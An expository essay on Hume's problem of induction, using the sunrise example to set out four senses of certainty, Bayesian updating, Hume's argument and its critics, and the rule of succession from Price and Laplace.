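# Can induction give certainty? Hume's problem and the sunrise

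## What is being asked: the next sunrise, every sunrise, and four meanings of certainty

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far is reasoning inductively, and so is a doctor who prescribes a drug because it helped earlier patients. Most of what people believe about the future rests on inferences like these. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 and again in 1748 that nobody can justify them without circular reasoning, and philosophers call this the problem of induction. A narrower question within it is whether induction can ever make a conclusion certain. The sunrise is the usual test case, partly because Hume used it and partly because few regularities have a longer record.

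Whether the sun will rise tomorrow and whether it will rise every day forever are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Henderson makes the same distinction in *The Problem of Induction*, using an example of Hume's. Past meals of bread seem to justify expecting the next similar piece to nourish, and also the general claim that bread of this sort nourishes. A next-case prediction is a claim about one coming instance, while a universal claim is about every instance. The formulas below use G for the universal claim that the sun rises every day forever.

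G is much the stronger of the two. If G is true then the sun rises tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise could happen and G still be false, so G can never be more probable than tomorrow's sunrise. Observation also bears on them differently. By tomorrow evening everyone will know whether the sun rose. No evening will ever come on which everyone knows that G is true, because there is always another morning, though a single failure would refute it. (Read literally, G is almost certainly false, since the sun is a star and will run out of fuel. In most of the literature the sunrise stands in for any regularity with a long record and no known exception.)

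Certainty is in doubt because an induction, unlike a deduction, can have true premises and a false conclusion. If every loaf on this shelf is rye and this loaf came from the shelf, then this loaf must be rye. But suppose we know only that every loaf anyone has taken from the shelf was rye, and we infer by induction that the next one will be too. We could be wrong, because somebody may have put a white loaf at the back. As Lipton points out in *Waiting for Hume*, the ancient Greek skeptic Sextus Empiricus had already seen that the particulars left out of an induction "may contravene the universal".

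Induction by definition leaves room for error, so it cannot give certainty in one sense of the word. But "certain" has at least four meanings that matter here, and the definition settles the question for only that one.

### Four things "certain" can mean

Hume himself used more than one meaning of certainty. In *Of the probability of chances*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*, he remarked that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would look ridiculous. He classed such expectations as "proofs", arguments from cause and effect that are "entirely free from doubt and uncertainty", though he added that experience is the only assurance anyone has of them. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, from 1748, he held that the sun's failing to rise is just as intelligible as its rising and "implies no more contradiction". These positions are consistent because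 an expectation can be free of doubt even though its failure is conceivable.

One meaning of certainty is a feeling without doubt, which philosophers call psychological certainty. A person can have it without good reason, like Fred in Moon's *Certainty*, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. How common the feeling is depends on how strictly one takes "without doubt". Peter Unger's *Ignorance* (1975), which Moon discusses, takes it very strictly: if you are certain of something, then nobody can ever be more certain of anything. On that standard hardly anyone is certain that cars exist, since people are surer of their own existence. By the everyday standard nearly everyone is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, but that leaves open whether they are entitled to the feeling.

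A second meaning is the impossibility of error given the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* gives the classical version, in which a claim is certain for a person who has access to a justification that implies it. Certainty in this sense differs from necessity. I might never have been born, so "I exist" is not a necessary truth, but I cannot be wrong when I think it. A true conjecture in arithmetic could not have been false, but a mathematician without a proof may still have good reason to doubt it. Much depends on what counts as evidence. A list of past sunrises does not imply another one. Some philosophers also count facts about the outside world as evidence, which makes more claims certain. The shelf of loaves is no longer a problem if "nobody put a white loaf there" is already part of the evidence, but that leaves open how a person came to have that evidence.

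Certainty can also mean a credence of exactly 1, where a credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring credence by bets: if you would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, your credence is 0.8. At a credence of 1 you would pay the full dollar, and you would risk everything you own to gain a penny. People rarely mean this when they call something certain, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they hesitate once the stakes are high. A credence very near 1 isn't the same as certainty either. If a lottery ticket has one chance in a million of winning, your credence that it will lose should be 0.999999, but most people would still deny that it is certain to lose. The betting test also fits G badly, because a bet on G can be lost but never collected, whereas a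 bet on tomorrow's sunrise can pay out tomorrow.

Finally, "certain" can mean that a person has a warrant to act as if the claim were true. Descartes called this moral certainty. *Certainty* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a version of the passage that describes it as certainty "sufficient to regulate our behaviour". Descartes allowed that what is morally certain may, absolutely speaking, be false. Someone walking home in no hurry, for example, acts as if one path is as good as any other without calculating the chance of being wrong. This warrant is the easiest of the four kinds of certainty to get, and it depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as the evidence.

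Many arguments about induction prove a point about one of these meanings and then draw a conclusion about another. Someone shows that acting on a claim is a good policy, and then calls the claim certain. Skeptics make the reverse mistake when they show that error is possible and conclude that people ought to feel doubt or bet less. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, makes this complaint about a recent statistical proposal that assigns G a "confidence" of 1 after an unbroken run of sunrises. He interprets the number as a rule to act as if G were true and drop it at the first failure, not as a measure of how far anyone should believe G.

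### Credence and Bayes's rule

Most modern work on the sunrise uses credences, and a rule for changing them. A person's credence in a claim before taking some evidence into account is the prior. Afterward it is the posterior. Bayes's rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. In words: multiply the prior by how probable the evidence would be if H were true, then divide by how probable the evidence was overall.

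Suppose a box holds ten coins, of which nine are fair and one has heads on both sides. You draw a coin without looking and toss it. Let H be the hypothesis that you drew the two-headed coin. The prior is 1/10. The coin lands heads. Heads had probability 1 if H is true and 1/2 if H is false, so its overall probability was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The posterior is therefore 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. You then toss the same coin again, using 0.18 as the new prior, and repeat. After five heads in a row the credence in H is about 0.78, and after ten it is about 0.991, but if any toss lands tails, it drops to 0.

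The credence never reaches 1, however many heads come up. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, so the probability that the coin is fair never falls to 0. If the prior for H is below 1, Bayes's rule gives a posterior of exactly 1 only when the evidence would have had probability 0 if H were false. Turning the coin over and seeing a second head would be such evidence.

The box also makes the prior easy to set, because you can count the coins. We have no such collection of suns to count, so much of the dispute over the sunrise is about what prior to use in place of that 1/10.

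### The constant-chance model

To apply Bayes's rule to the sunrise, we have to specify how probable the record of past sunrises would be under each hypothesis. This is usually done with the constant-chance model, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The model assumes that the sun has the same unknown chance θ (theta) of rising each day. It also assumes that the days are independent, so once θ is fixed, whether the sun rose yesterday doesn't affect the chance that it rises today. The probability of n sunrises in n days is then θⁿ. A person's uncertainty about the sun becomes uncertainty about θ, and the record of sunrises shifts their credence toward high values of θ.

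Independence here means that if you knew θ, the past record would not help you predict the next sunrise, just as past tosses of a coin you know to be fair don't help you predict the next toss. The record matters because it is evidence about θ, which also applies to tomorrow.

Both assumptions are substantial. Independence is plainly wrong for the actual sun, because anything that destroyed it on Tuesday would also prevent Wednesday's sunrise. Assuming "the same chance every day" already implies that the future resembles the past. This claim is modest, since it leaves the value of θ open, but it is closely related to the assumption that Hume said nobody could justify. Any assurance the model gives therefore depends on the chance of a sunrise actually being constant. People still use the model because it is the simplest one in which they can calculate an answer, and because it lets those who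 disagree about induction state their disagreement precisely.

Within the model, writers identify G with θ = 1 because an endless run of sunrises has a probability above 0 only if θ = 1. If θ is 0.999999, the sun has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to rise on any given day. The probability that it rises on each of the next million days, about 2,700 years, is then roughly 37 percent. For ten million days it is about 1 in 22,000. For any θ below 1, however close, the probability of an unbroken run shrinks toward 0 as the run gets longer.

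### Probability 1 is not logical certainty

An event with probability 0 can be possible, though. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that the first toss is heads is 1/2, that the first two are heads is 1/4, and that the first twenty are heads is less than one in a million. An endless run of heads must be less probable than every finite run, so in the standard theory its probability is 0. It is still logically possible, because each toss can land heads and no particular toss has to land tails. Every particular endless sequence of heads and tails also has probability 0, yet one of them would occur if the coin were tossed forever.

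So "a tail will turn up sooner or later" has probability 1 and could be false. Some philosophers dislike this and would give an endless run of heads an infinitesimal probability, greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Whether that can be made consistent is disputed, and work on the sunrise mostly uses the standard theory, in which proving that a claim has probability 1 does not prove that it cannot fail. Similarly, G is not quite equivalent to θ = 1, because a sun with θ = 0.5 could logically rise every day forever.

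Bayes's rule can never lower a credence of exactly 1. Suppose P(G) = 1. Then the probability that G is false and E happens is 0, so P(G and E) = P(E), and P(G | E) = P(E)/P(E) = 1. Costa credits Karl Popper with the point that such a belief makes learning impossible. Costa states the result for every E, but strictly it requires P(E) to be above 0. If E is a morning without a sunrise, someone with P(G) = 1 gave E probability 0, so the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

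In the box example, a person who reached a probability of 0.991 that the coin is two-headed by tossing it drops to 0 on seeing a tail. If a person began at exactly 1, perhaps because a friend swore that all ten coins were two-headed, Bayes's rule does not determine what they should believe after seeing a tail. No run of heads can raise a prior of exactly 0, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0.

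Bayes's rule does not let a credence of 1 fall, so anyone who wants certainty that new evidence can take away must change something. The philosopher Timothy Williamson changes how probabilities are updated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lets a claim have probability 1 at one time and lose it later, when further evidence destroys the knowledge it rested on. The proposal that Costa criticizes instead measures confidence with a quantity other than credence, which can stay at 1 for G through a million mornings and fall to 0 on the next.

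## Hume's argument, premise by premise

Hume wanted to know how people get from what they have observed to what they have not. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a chapter of the 1739 *Treatise*, he used flame and heat as an example. We remember that flame and heat have always gone together, so when we see a flame we expect heat. Looking harder at the flame would not tell us to expect heat, because we can imagine a flame without heat and there is no contradiction in it. We learn the connection only from experience, but our experience is of past flames and our expectation is about this one. Hume asked whether reasoning takes us from "flames have always been hot" to "this flame will be hot", and he concluded that it does not.

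With the sunrise in place of the flame, the argument runs as follows. The list is a shortened version of a reconstruction by Henderson.

1. To infer tomorrow's sunrise from past sunrises, a person must assume the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Any reasoning in support of that principle is either demonstrative or probable.
3. Demonstrative reasoning proves only claims whose denial is a contradiction.
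4. A change in the course of nature involves no contradiction.
5. So no demonstrative reasoning supports the uniformity principle.
6. All probable reasoning assumes the uniformity principle.
7. Reasoning that assumes a principle cannot support it.
8. So no probable reasoning supports the uniformity principle.
9. So no reasoning supports the uniformity principle, and none leads from past sunrises to tomorrow's.

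The uniformity principle is needed because, without it, a list of past sunrises gives information only about past mornings. In *Sceptical Doubts*, his 1748 version of the argument, Hume wrote that if we suspected the past might be no rule for the future, all our experience would become useless.

Hume divides reasoning into demonstrative and probable, two words whose meanings have since changed. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, compares ideas and takes nothing from observation. Probable reasoning starts from something a person has seen or remembers. "Probable" here has nothing to do with numbers between 0 and 1, and it covers even arguments that leave no doubt. Henderson points out that reading "demonstrative" as "deductive", as some readers do, would undermine the argument. "Every day has a sunrise and tomorrow is a day, so tomorrow has a sunrise" is a valid deduction, but its conclusion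 could be false because its first premise could be. If the two kinds are instead divided by whether the reasoning takes anything from observation, there is no third kind.

Hume argued that nobody can demonstrate the uniformity principle because we can conceive of nature changing, so that snow tastes of salt, or trees flourish in December and decay in June. He held that whatever we can distinctly conceive contains no contradiction. This is doubtful as a general rule, since a mathematician may seem to conceive that a conjecture is false and later prove it true. But the argument doesn't need the rule, because we can describe without contradiction a world that follows today's physics until midnight and a different physics afterward.

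Defending the uniformity principle from experience is circular. Every day that was once in the future turned out to be much like the days before it, but all those days are now past. To infer that days still to come will follow the same pattern, one must assume the uniformity principle, which the defense was meant to prove.

Hume also considered the reply that the regularity shows objects have some underlying power, which will go on producing its effect. He granted the power for the sake of argument. Past experience shows at most that an object had the power at the time, and since we perceive only the object's outward qualities, the power could lapse while those qualities stayed the same. If someone answers that powers have always stayed with their objects so far, Hume asks why that should continue, and the exchange can go on without end. Modern physics explains the sunrise by the earth's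 rotation, but we can also ask why the laws that keep the earth rotating should continue to hold.

The conclusion that inductions are unjustified needs one more premise, that an inference is justified only if some reasoning supports it. Henderson reports that the commentators Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume took this step. On their reading, he was making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not cause us to make these inferences. One of his arguments is certainly psychological. A child who has touched a candle flame keeps away from candles without using any subtle defense of uniformity that a philosopher might construct. This is good evidence that children do not learn by argument, but it is no evidence that an argument could not justify what they do, so the numbered steps matter whether or not Hume himself drew the skeptical conclusion from them.

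### Why "only probable" does not help

Hume also rejected giving up certainty and settling for the claim that the sun will very probably rise tomorrow. In *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, his 1740 summary of the *Treatise*, he imagined Adam with perfect reasoning powers and held that Adam could not prove even by probable arguments that the future must conform to the past.

In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume supposes that an observer has found by long observation that nineteen of every twenty ships that go to sea return. When she sees twenty ships leave port, she expects one not to return. She claims no certainty about any particular ship, but she depends on the uniformity principle as much as someone who expects the sunrise does, because nineteen in twenty is a ratio among past voyages. If the seas could change tonight, the ratio could change too. She might say that such a change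 is improbable because the seas have rarely changed, but then she is again using the past as a guide.

Hume made a separate argument about dice. Suppose four sides of a die carry one figure and two sides carry another. We say the first figure is more likely to come up. According to Hume, this only means that more of the equal chances favor that figure, and it does not explain why we should expect it. A modern reader may answer that being rational includes believing in proportion to known chances. That seems a fair answer for a die, whose chances can be read off its shape. It does not help with the sun, because we can learn its chance of rising only from the record of past sunrises.

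Henderson points out a gap in the step about demonstration. Nobody can demonstrate that the next loaf will nourish, because we can conceive that it won't. But a loaf that poisoned someone would not refute the claim that, given the record of past loaves, the next one is very likely to nourish. So being able to conceive of the sun not rising does not rule out a mathematical proof that sunrise is highly probable given the record. If such a proof existed and relied on nothing else learned from observation, Hume would be wrong about probability.

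The laws of probability alone do not justify expecting another sunrise. Someone can obey them all and still think that every possible sequence of mornings is equally probable. Over three mornings there are eight sequences of sunrise and no sunrise, and she gives each of them 1/8. After two sunrises only two sequences remain, one ending with a sunrise and one without. They are still equally probable, so her credence in a third sunrise is 1/2. After a million sunrises, her credence in the next one would still be 1/2. To get a high probability from the record, she would have to start from a different prior, and that prior would have the same role as the uniformity principle in Hume's argument.

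In *Bayesianism and the Traditional Problem of Induction*, Okasha (2005) agrees that Bayesian methods do not solve Hume's problem in the way that some earlier theories of probability aimed to. But he argues that in one important respect Hume's challenge does not simply carry over to degrees of belief. One consideration in his favor is that no credence is obviously neutral. If belief is all or nothing, a skeptic can decline to believe either way, but a person who assigns credences and treats all sequences as equally likely still has an opinion. In the constant-chance model, she is certain that θ is exactly 1/2, and she thinks twenty sunrises in a row are as unlikely as twenty heads from a fair coin. This strong view about the sun needs defending as much as the ordinary one does.

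### Proofs, probabilities and custom

Hume did not conclude that anyone should doubt the sunrise. Five chapters after the argument in the *Treatise*, he remarks that it would be ridiculous to call the sunrise only probable, and he makes a similar point in the 1748 *Enquiry*. There, in the section *Of Probability*, he notes that John Locke divided all arguments into demonstrative and probable, which makes it only probable that the sun will rise tomorrow or that all men must die. Hume thought this strayed too far from ordinary speech, so he again separated proofs from probabilities. His main argument uses the older twofold division, so its "probable reasoning" includes proofs. In his preferred vocabulary, the expectation of a sunrise is therefore a proof, and he can still hold that no reasoning supports the principle behind it.

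Hume distinguishes a proof from a probability by whether past experience contains exceptions. Fire has always burned people and water has always suffocated them, but rhubarb has not always worked as a purge, nor opium as a sleeping drug. We allow for past failures in proportion to their number, and if there have been none, we expect the usual effect with the greatest assurance. Hume thought this assurance builds up gradually. The first instance has little or no force, the second adds something, and the change from probability to proof is often too gradual to notice. By contrast, no number of heads could bring our credence that the coin was two-headed up to 1. Hume was describing how people become sure, and they can become fully sure even when the calculated probability stays below 1.

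Hume called the source of this assurance custom, or habit. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, he supported this by comparing one instance with many. A person who reasons about one circle reaches the same conclusions she would reach by surveying every circle in the universe. But someone who has seen only one body move after another struck it would not infer that all bodies do so, while someone who has seen a thousand cases would. Since the thousandth case is no different from the first, Hume concluded that it adds nothing new for reasoning to use, though it can strengthen a habit.

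This is less convincing than it was in 1748. In the coin example, the tenth head in a row was evidence even though it looked exactly like the first. So repetition can affect reasoning as well as habit. But the reasoning needs a prior, and Hume could ask where that prior came from.

Custom also explains how a person can be sure of something while seeing that it could fail. For Hume, to believe something is to conceive it in a particularly vivid and steady way, and we cannot do this at will. We can imagine a man's head on a horse's body, but we cannot choose to believe that such an animal has lived. Hume wrote in the *Abstract* that he could always conceive the contrary of a matter of fact, though he could not always believe it. We can imagine a morning without a sunrise, which is all the argument about demonstration requires. But after enough mornings we cannot believe that such a morning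 will come, so we expect the sunrise without doubt.

It is less clear whether custom also justifies the expectation. Hume observed that our habits have so far matched the course of nature, which he called a "pre-established harmony". He thought instinct safer than reason for something so necessary to survival, since reason is slow and often mistaken. But the harmony is a fact about the past, so using it to justify trusting habit tomorrow would be circular. Habits can also mislead, and Hume admitted that education can produce belief by repeating something that nobody has experienced. However, Henderson notes that Hume later gave rules for judging causes and effects, so Hume evidently thought some of these inferences better than others.

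Hume's argument affects the four meanings of "certain" differently. It does not threaten the feeling of having no doubt, which he expected no argument ever to remove. But past sunrises alone cannot make error impossible. The conceivability of a change in nature is enough to show this, without the argument that induction can only be justified in a circle. In *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism*, the philosopher David Stove distinguishes this modest result, inductive fallibilism, from inductive skepticism, the much stronger view that past cases give no reason to expect anything. By Stove's account, inductive skepticism attracted no adherents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and even fallibilism had little lasting effect on the confidence that Newton's physics inspired.

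Because of this circularity, anyone who thinks reason alone requires a credence of 1 in tomorrow's sunrise, or even 0.99, has to explain where that number comes from without relying on the past as a guide. Hume did not object to acting on the expectation that the sun will rise. He wrote that "as an agent" he was quite satisfied, and that he was asking his question as a philosopher.

### One uniformity principle or many

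Most replies to Hume concede that inductions can fail but dispute the skepticism. One reply is that the uniformity principle is hard to state, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. Miller, in *How little uniformity need an inductive inference presuppose?*, remarks that it is difficult to find a version that is not "uninterestingly false". The principle that everything goes on as before is false. A weaker principle, that some things do, may be true, but it doesn't help us decide whether sunrises are among them. Nelson Goodman raised a related difficulty, that one record can fit several regularities that imply different futures.

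Perhaps, then, there is no single principle that all inductions share. Okasha, in *Does Hume's Argument Against Induction Rest On a Quantifier-Shift Fallacy?*, discusses a charge to this effect that Elliott Sober had made in 1988. Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that there is one woman who is everyone's mother. Likewise, it may be true that

- for every inductive inference, there is some assumption on which it depends,

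and false that

- there is some assumption on which every inductive inference depends.

Hume needs the second statement to show that the reasoning is circular, but according to the charge he has shown only the first. Expecting the sunrise may depend on the assumption that the earth will keep rotating. Evidence about how rotating bodies behave supports that assumption, and the inference from this evidence depends on a further assumption, perhaps that bodies in the sky behave like bodies in a laboratory. No one uses a principle to support itself at any stage.

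A regress now replaces the circle, because each assumption rests on a further induction with an assumption of its own. Henderson reports that Sober thinks the skeptical conclusion survives, while the philosopher John Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly. Okasha, Henderson adds, suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle.

Sober's reaction seems right for anybody asking Hume's question. Each assumption in the chain is about things nobody has observed. If the chain stops, it stops at an unsupported assumption of that kind, and if it never stops, nobody has ever completed the justification. A skeptic can also ask about people with little background knowledge, such as an observer who has seen many sunrises but knows nothing about the Earth's rotation. Her only evidence is the record of past sunrises, which is the kind of evidence Hume had in mind, and replacing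 one principle with many does not help her.

The objection does allow someone to accept the assumption needed to predict tomorrow's sunrise and reject the stronger one needed for G. But neither assumption rules out failure unless it is itself certain. The fallibilist result does not depend on a shared principle, because we can conceive of a morning without a sunrise whatever the inference assumes.

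### Justifying induction by its record

Other philosophers accept that the defense of induction is circular but deny that this is a fault. They argue that most inductive inferences have led to true conclusions in the past. By induction, they conclude that most inductive inferences lead to true conclusions. Henderson distinguishes two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, which makes it worthless. The argument from induction's record is only rule-circular. Its premise is a historical fact, but it uses the rule of induction to conclude that the rule is reliable.

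Rule-circularity has two main defenses. James Van Cleve holds that a rule can give us justified beliefs as long as it is reliable, even if we have not shown that it is. A child with good eyesight learns that there is a cup on the table without first having her eyes tested. Other defenders point out that deduction has the same problem. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that p is true, and that if p is true then q is true, but will not accept q. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, that if both of those things are true then q is true, but the tortoise still refuses to conclude q, and adding more premises does not change his mind. Nobody can argue a person into using a rule of inference if he will not use any.

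The counter-inductivist, who expects what has mostly happened to stop happening, is a test case for these defenses. The sun has always risen, so each day he predicts that it will not rise the next, and he has been wrong almost every morning of his life. When someone suggests that he change his method, he replies that it has mostly failed, and that what has mostly happened will not continue, so from now on it will mostly succeed. He is using his rule to defend his rule, as the argument from induction's record does. Two people can therefore each justify their own method from the same history while expecting opposite things tomorrow.

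David Papineau, who defends the rule-circular argument, concedes that it is "not supposed to do very much". It will not persuade a skeptic or a counter-inductivist, but it lets people who already trust induction check that their beliefs fit together. The check could have failed, because if most past inductions had turned out wrong, an inductive reasoner would have had to conclude that induction is unreliable. Van Cleve's defense is also conditional. It holds that our inductive beliefs are justified if induction is reliable, but Hume asked whether induction will go on being reliable.

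Some philosophers, notably Hans Reichenbach and more recently Gerhard Schurz, have therefore tried to show that induction is the best available method without assuming that it will succeed.

### Kant and Strawson

Immanuel Kant rejected the premise that reasoning without observation can prove only claims whose denial is a contradiction. "Bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, which means roughly that it is true by virtue of its concepts. "My bike tyre is flat" is synthetic, and someone has to check the tyre to know whether it is true. Hume assumed that everything knowable without observation is analytic. Kant argued that some synthetic claims are also knowable without observation, because experience would be impossible unless they were true, and he thought one of them was that events have a causal order.

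Kant's argument depends on how we tell a sequence of events in the world from a sequence in our own perceptions. A person looking over a house may see either the roof or the door first, and the house does not change. But someone watching a ship go downstream must see it upstream first. Kant held that we can treat the order of our perceptions as the order of real events only if we take the events to follow one another according to a rule. Without causal order, he concluded, we would have a jumble of perceptions and no experience of a world.

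If this is right, it still does not follow that the sun will rise tomorrow. If a stray star tore the earth out of its orbit tonight, the missing sunrise would have a cause, and causal order would be intact. We can know that events follow some rule without knowing which one, and we need observation to find that out. Kant's argument is also about the conditions for having experience, so at most it would guarantee that any experiences people have tomorrow will be orderly, not that anyone will have them. So even if Kant's argument succeeded completely, both the next sunrise and G would remain uncertain.

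P. F. Strawson thought in 1952 that there was something wrong with demanding a justification of induction. When we ask whether a particular belief is reasonable, we check it against our usual standards of evidence. Someone who believes that all f's are g because he has met many f's in varied circumstances, and every one was g, has good grounds, because that is what having good grounds means. Henderson relates Strawson's comparison with the law. We can check whether a particular act is legal by consulting the law of the land, but it makes no sense to ask whether the law as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to consult. Strawson thought that we can likewise ask whether a particular induction is reasonable, but not whether induction in general is.

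The comparison leaves room for other questions, though. We can sensibly ask whether a legal system as a whole is just, or whether it keeps the peace. Similarly, we can grant that inductive beliefs are by definition reasonable and still ask whether they will turn out true. If everyone in a village forecast the weather from tea leaves, and "a reasonable forecast" meant one that followed the leaves, the villagers would be using the word correctly when they called such a forecast reasonable, but the forecast could still be wrong. Induction has a far better record than tea leaves, but citing that record as a reason to trust induction tomorrow repeats the circular argument.

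Strawson gives a good answer to a skeptic who says that it is unreasonable to expect the sunrise, because the expectation is plainly reasonable by the ordinary standard. But his answer does not guarantee that the sun will rise. People who expected another sunrise after the last one would be just as reasonable as we are.

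## The probability of the next sunrise

In 1763, fifteen years after Hume's *Enquiry*, the British moral philosopher Richard Price calculated how much assurance a run of sunrises gives. His friend Thomas Bayes, a minister and mathematician, had died in 1761 and left an unfinished essay on probability. Price edited it for the Royal Society and added an appendix of worked examples. *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) recounts that Price also ordered fifty offprints under a bolder title, which promised the exact probability of all conclusions founded on induction. We can only guess whether Bayes himself was answering Hume, but Price certainly was, since in 1767 he reused the appendix's calculations, with the same numbers, in a book attacking Hume's essay on miracles.

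Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun disappear on the first night and has no idea whether it will come back. Once it has come back, Price wrote, there are odds of 3 to 1 "for some probability" of another return. Stigler explains that "some probability" means a chance better than one half. So 3 to 1 is the odds that θ, the unknown daily chance of a sunrise in the constant-chance model, is above 1/2, not the odds of a sunrise tomorrow. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, then after one return the probability that θ is below 1/2 is (1/2)², or 1/4. After two returns the odds that θ is above 1/2 are 7 to 1, and after three they are 15 to 1.

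Price left the first sunrise out of his calculation, so ten sunrises count as nine returns of the sun. He compared nature to a die with an unlimited number of unknown faces. Before the first throw, nobody could have named the face that would come up, and the throw shows only that the die has such a face. After that, one can ask how many of the faces are like it and begin the calculation.

Price held that no finite number of the sun's returns would produce "absolute or physical certainty". A distinction he made in an earlier book, as described by Stigler, helps explain the word "physical". Price separated the kind of impossibility people usually have in mind, like throwing one chosen face of a million-sided die, from physical impossibility, like throwing a face the die does not have. A million sunrises can make a failure to rise look very unlikely, like throwing the chosen face, but they cannot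 show that it is physically impossible.

Price calculated that after a million sunrises, the odds of another are about as likely as not to be better than roughly 1,400,000 to 1. In his 1767 book he applied the same figures to the tides. If the tide has come in a million times and each further tide has odds of 1,600,000 to 1 in its favor, the chance that the next million tides all arrive is only about 0.535. Hume had called such expectations proofs, free from doubt. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, reads Price's appendix as a rebuttal of Hume, because Price insisted that uniform experience never proves that events will always conform to it, and always leaves some reason against that conclusion.

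### Laplace's rule

Price calculated the probability that a sunrise is more likely than not, whereas Laplace calculated the probability of the next sunrise. Laplace's formula, (n+1)/(n+2) after n sunrises in n days, later became known as the "rule of succession". It follows from the constant-chance model in four steps.

1. Give θ a uniform prior, which means that the probability of θ lying in any interval between 0 and 1 equals the length of the interval. The prior density is 1 everywhere.
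2. For a given θ, the probability of n sunrises in n days is θⁿ.
3. Apply Bayes's rule. Multiply the prior by θⁿ, then divide by the overall probability of the record, ∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n+1). The posterior density is (n+1)θⁿ, which piles up near θ = 1 as n grows.
4. If we knew θ, the probability of the next sunrise would be θ. Since we don't, we average θ over the posterior: ∫₀¹ θ × (n+1)θⁿ dθ = (n+1)/(n+2).

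Bayes had pictured the unknown chance with balls thrown on a level table, and a version of his picture gives the same answer without calculus. Each ball is equally likely to stop anywhere between the left edge and the right. The place where the first ball stops is marked, and its position is θ. Each later ball that stops to the left of the mark counts as a sunrise. If n balls have all stopped to the left, the marked ball is the rightmost of n+1. The next ball breaks the run only if it is the rightmost of all n+2. Each ball is equally likely to be the rightmost, so the probability of a break is 1/(n+2).

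Laplace applied the rule to the sun in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He put the earliest epoch of history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds on another sunrise were 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who knows the astronomy can be far surer. Lee (2020), in *Resolving the Induction Problem*, mistakenly says that Laplace took the universe to be about 6,000 years old from a literal reading of the Bible, and uses 2,190,000 days. The French text, *Essai philosophique sur les probabilités*, has "cinq mille ans" and counts from the beginning of recorded history, with no mention of the creation. Either count gives a probability of about 0.9999995.

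Laplace also corrected the naturalist Buffon, who had put the chance that the sun fails to rise after n sunrises at 1/2ⁿ. After ten sunrises, Buffon's formula gives odds of 1,023 to 1 on the next one, and Laplace's gives 11 to 1. Price's method also gives 1,023 to 1 after ten sunrises, but as the odds that θ exceeds 1/2. It takes many more sunrises to become almost sure of the next one than to become almost sure that a sunrise is more likely than not.

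### Many sunrises in a row

The rule also gives the probability of a run. After n sunrises, the next has probability (n+1)/(n+2). If it happens, the one after has probability (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. To get the probability of m further sunrises, multiply:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1).

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Setting m equal to n gives (n+1)/(2n+1), which is just over one half. By Laplace's reasoning, then, someone who has seen the sun rise every day for 5,000 years should give about even odds that it will rise every day for the next 5,000. The probability of an unbroken run stays above 99 percent for only about fifty years, and it falls to about 1 in 11 for a run ten times as long as the record.

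Many people will find this far too pessimistic because of what they know about the earth and the sun. But the calculation also shows how weak a high probability for the next case can be. Odds of 1.8 million to 1 on a sunrise tomorrow are compatible with even odds that the sun will rise every day for a period that is short compared with the sun's lifetime. As m increases, the fraction falls toward 0, which is a problem for G.

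### How much depends on the prior

The uniform prior is supposed to express ignorance of θ, but other priors could do so too. If I know nothing about the chance of one sunrise, I also know nothing about the chance of two in a row, which is θ². If I therefore treat all values of θ² as equally likely, values of θ near 1 get more weight than values near 0. The probability of the next sunrise becomes (n+2)/(n+3), so two expressions of the same ignorance give different answers. The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a way of constructing priors that avoids this conflict, because it gives equivalent results whichever scale one starts from. For θ it gives the Beta(1/2,1/2) prior, which puts extra weight near both 0 and 1 and makes the probability of the next sunrise (n+1/2)/(n+1).

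These priors all belong to the Beta(a,b) family, in which n sunrises without a failure give a probability of (n+a)/(n+a+b) for the next. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). Lee cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes for interpreting a and b as the numbers of successes and failures seen before the record begins. On this interpretation, Laplace's supposedly ignorant observer starts with one sunrise and one failure, and that failure keeps the probability below 1 however many sunrises follow.

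| Prior for θ | After 1 sunrise | After 10 sunrises | Odds on the next after 1,826,213 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 2/3 | 11/12 | 1,826,214 to 1 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 3/4 | 21/22 | 3,652,427 to 1 |
| Uniform for θ², Beta(2,1) | 3/4 | 12/13 | 1,826,215 to 1 |
| Strong pessimist, Beta(1, 1,000,000) | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1.8 to 1 |
| All weight on θ = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |

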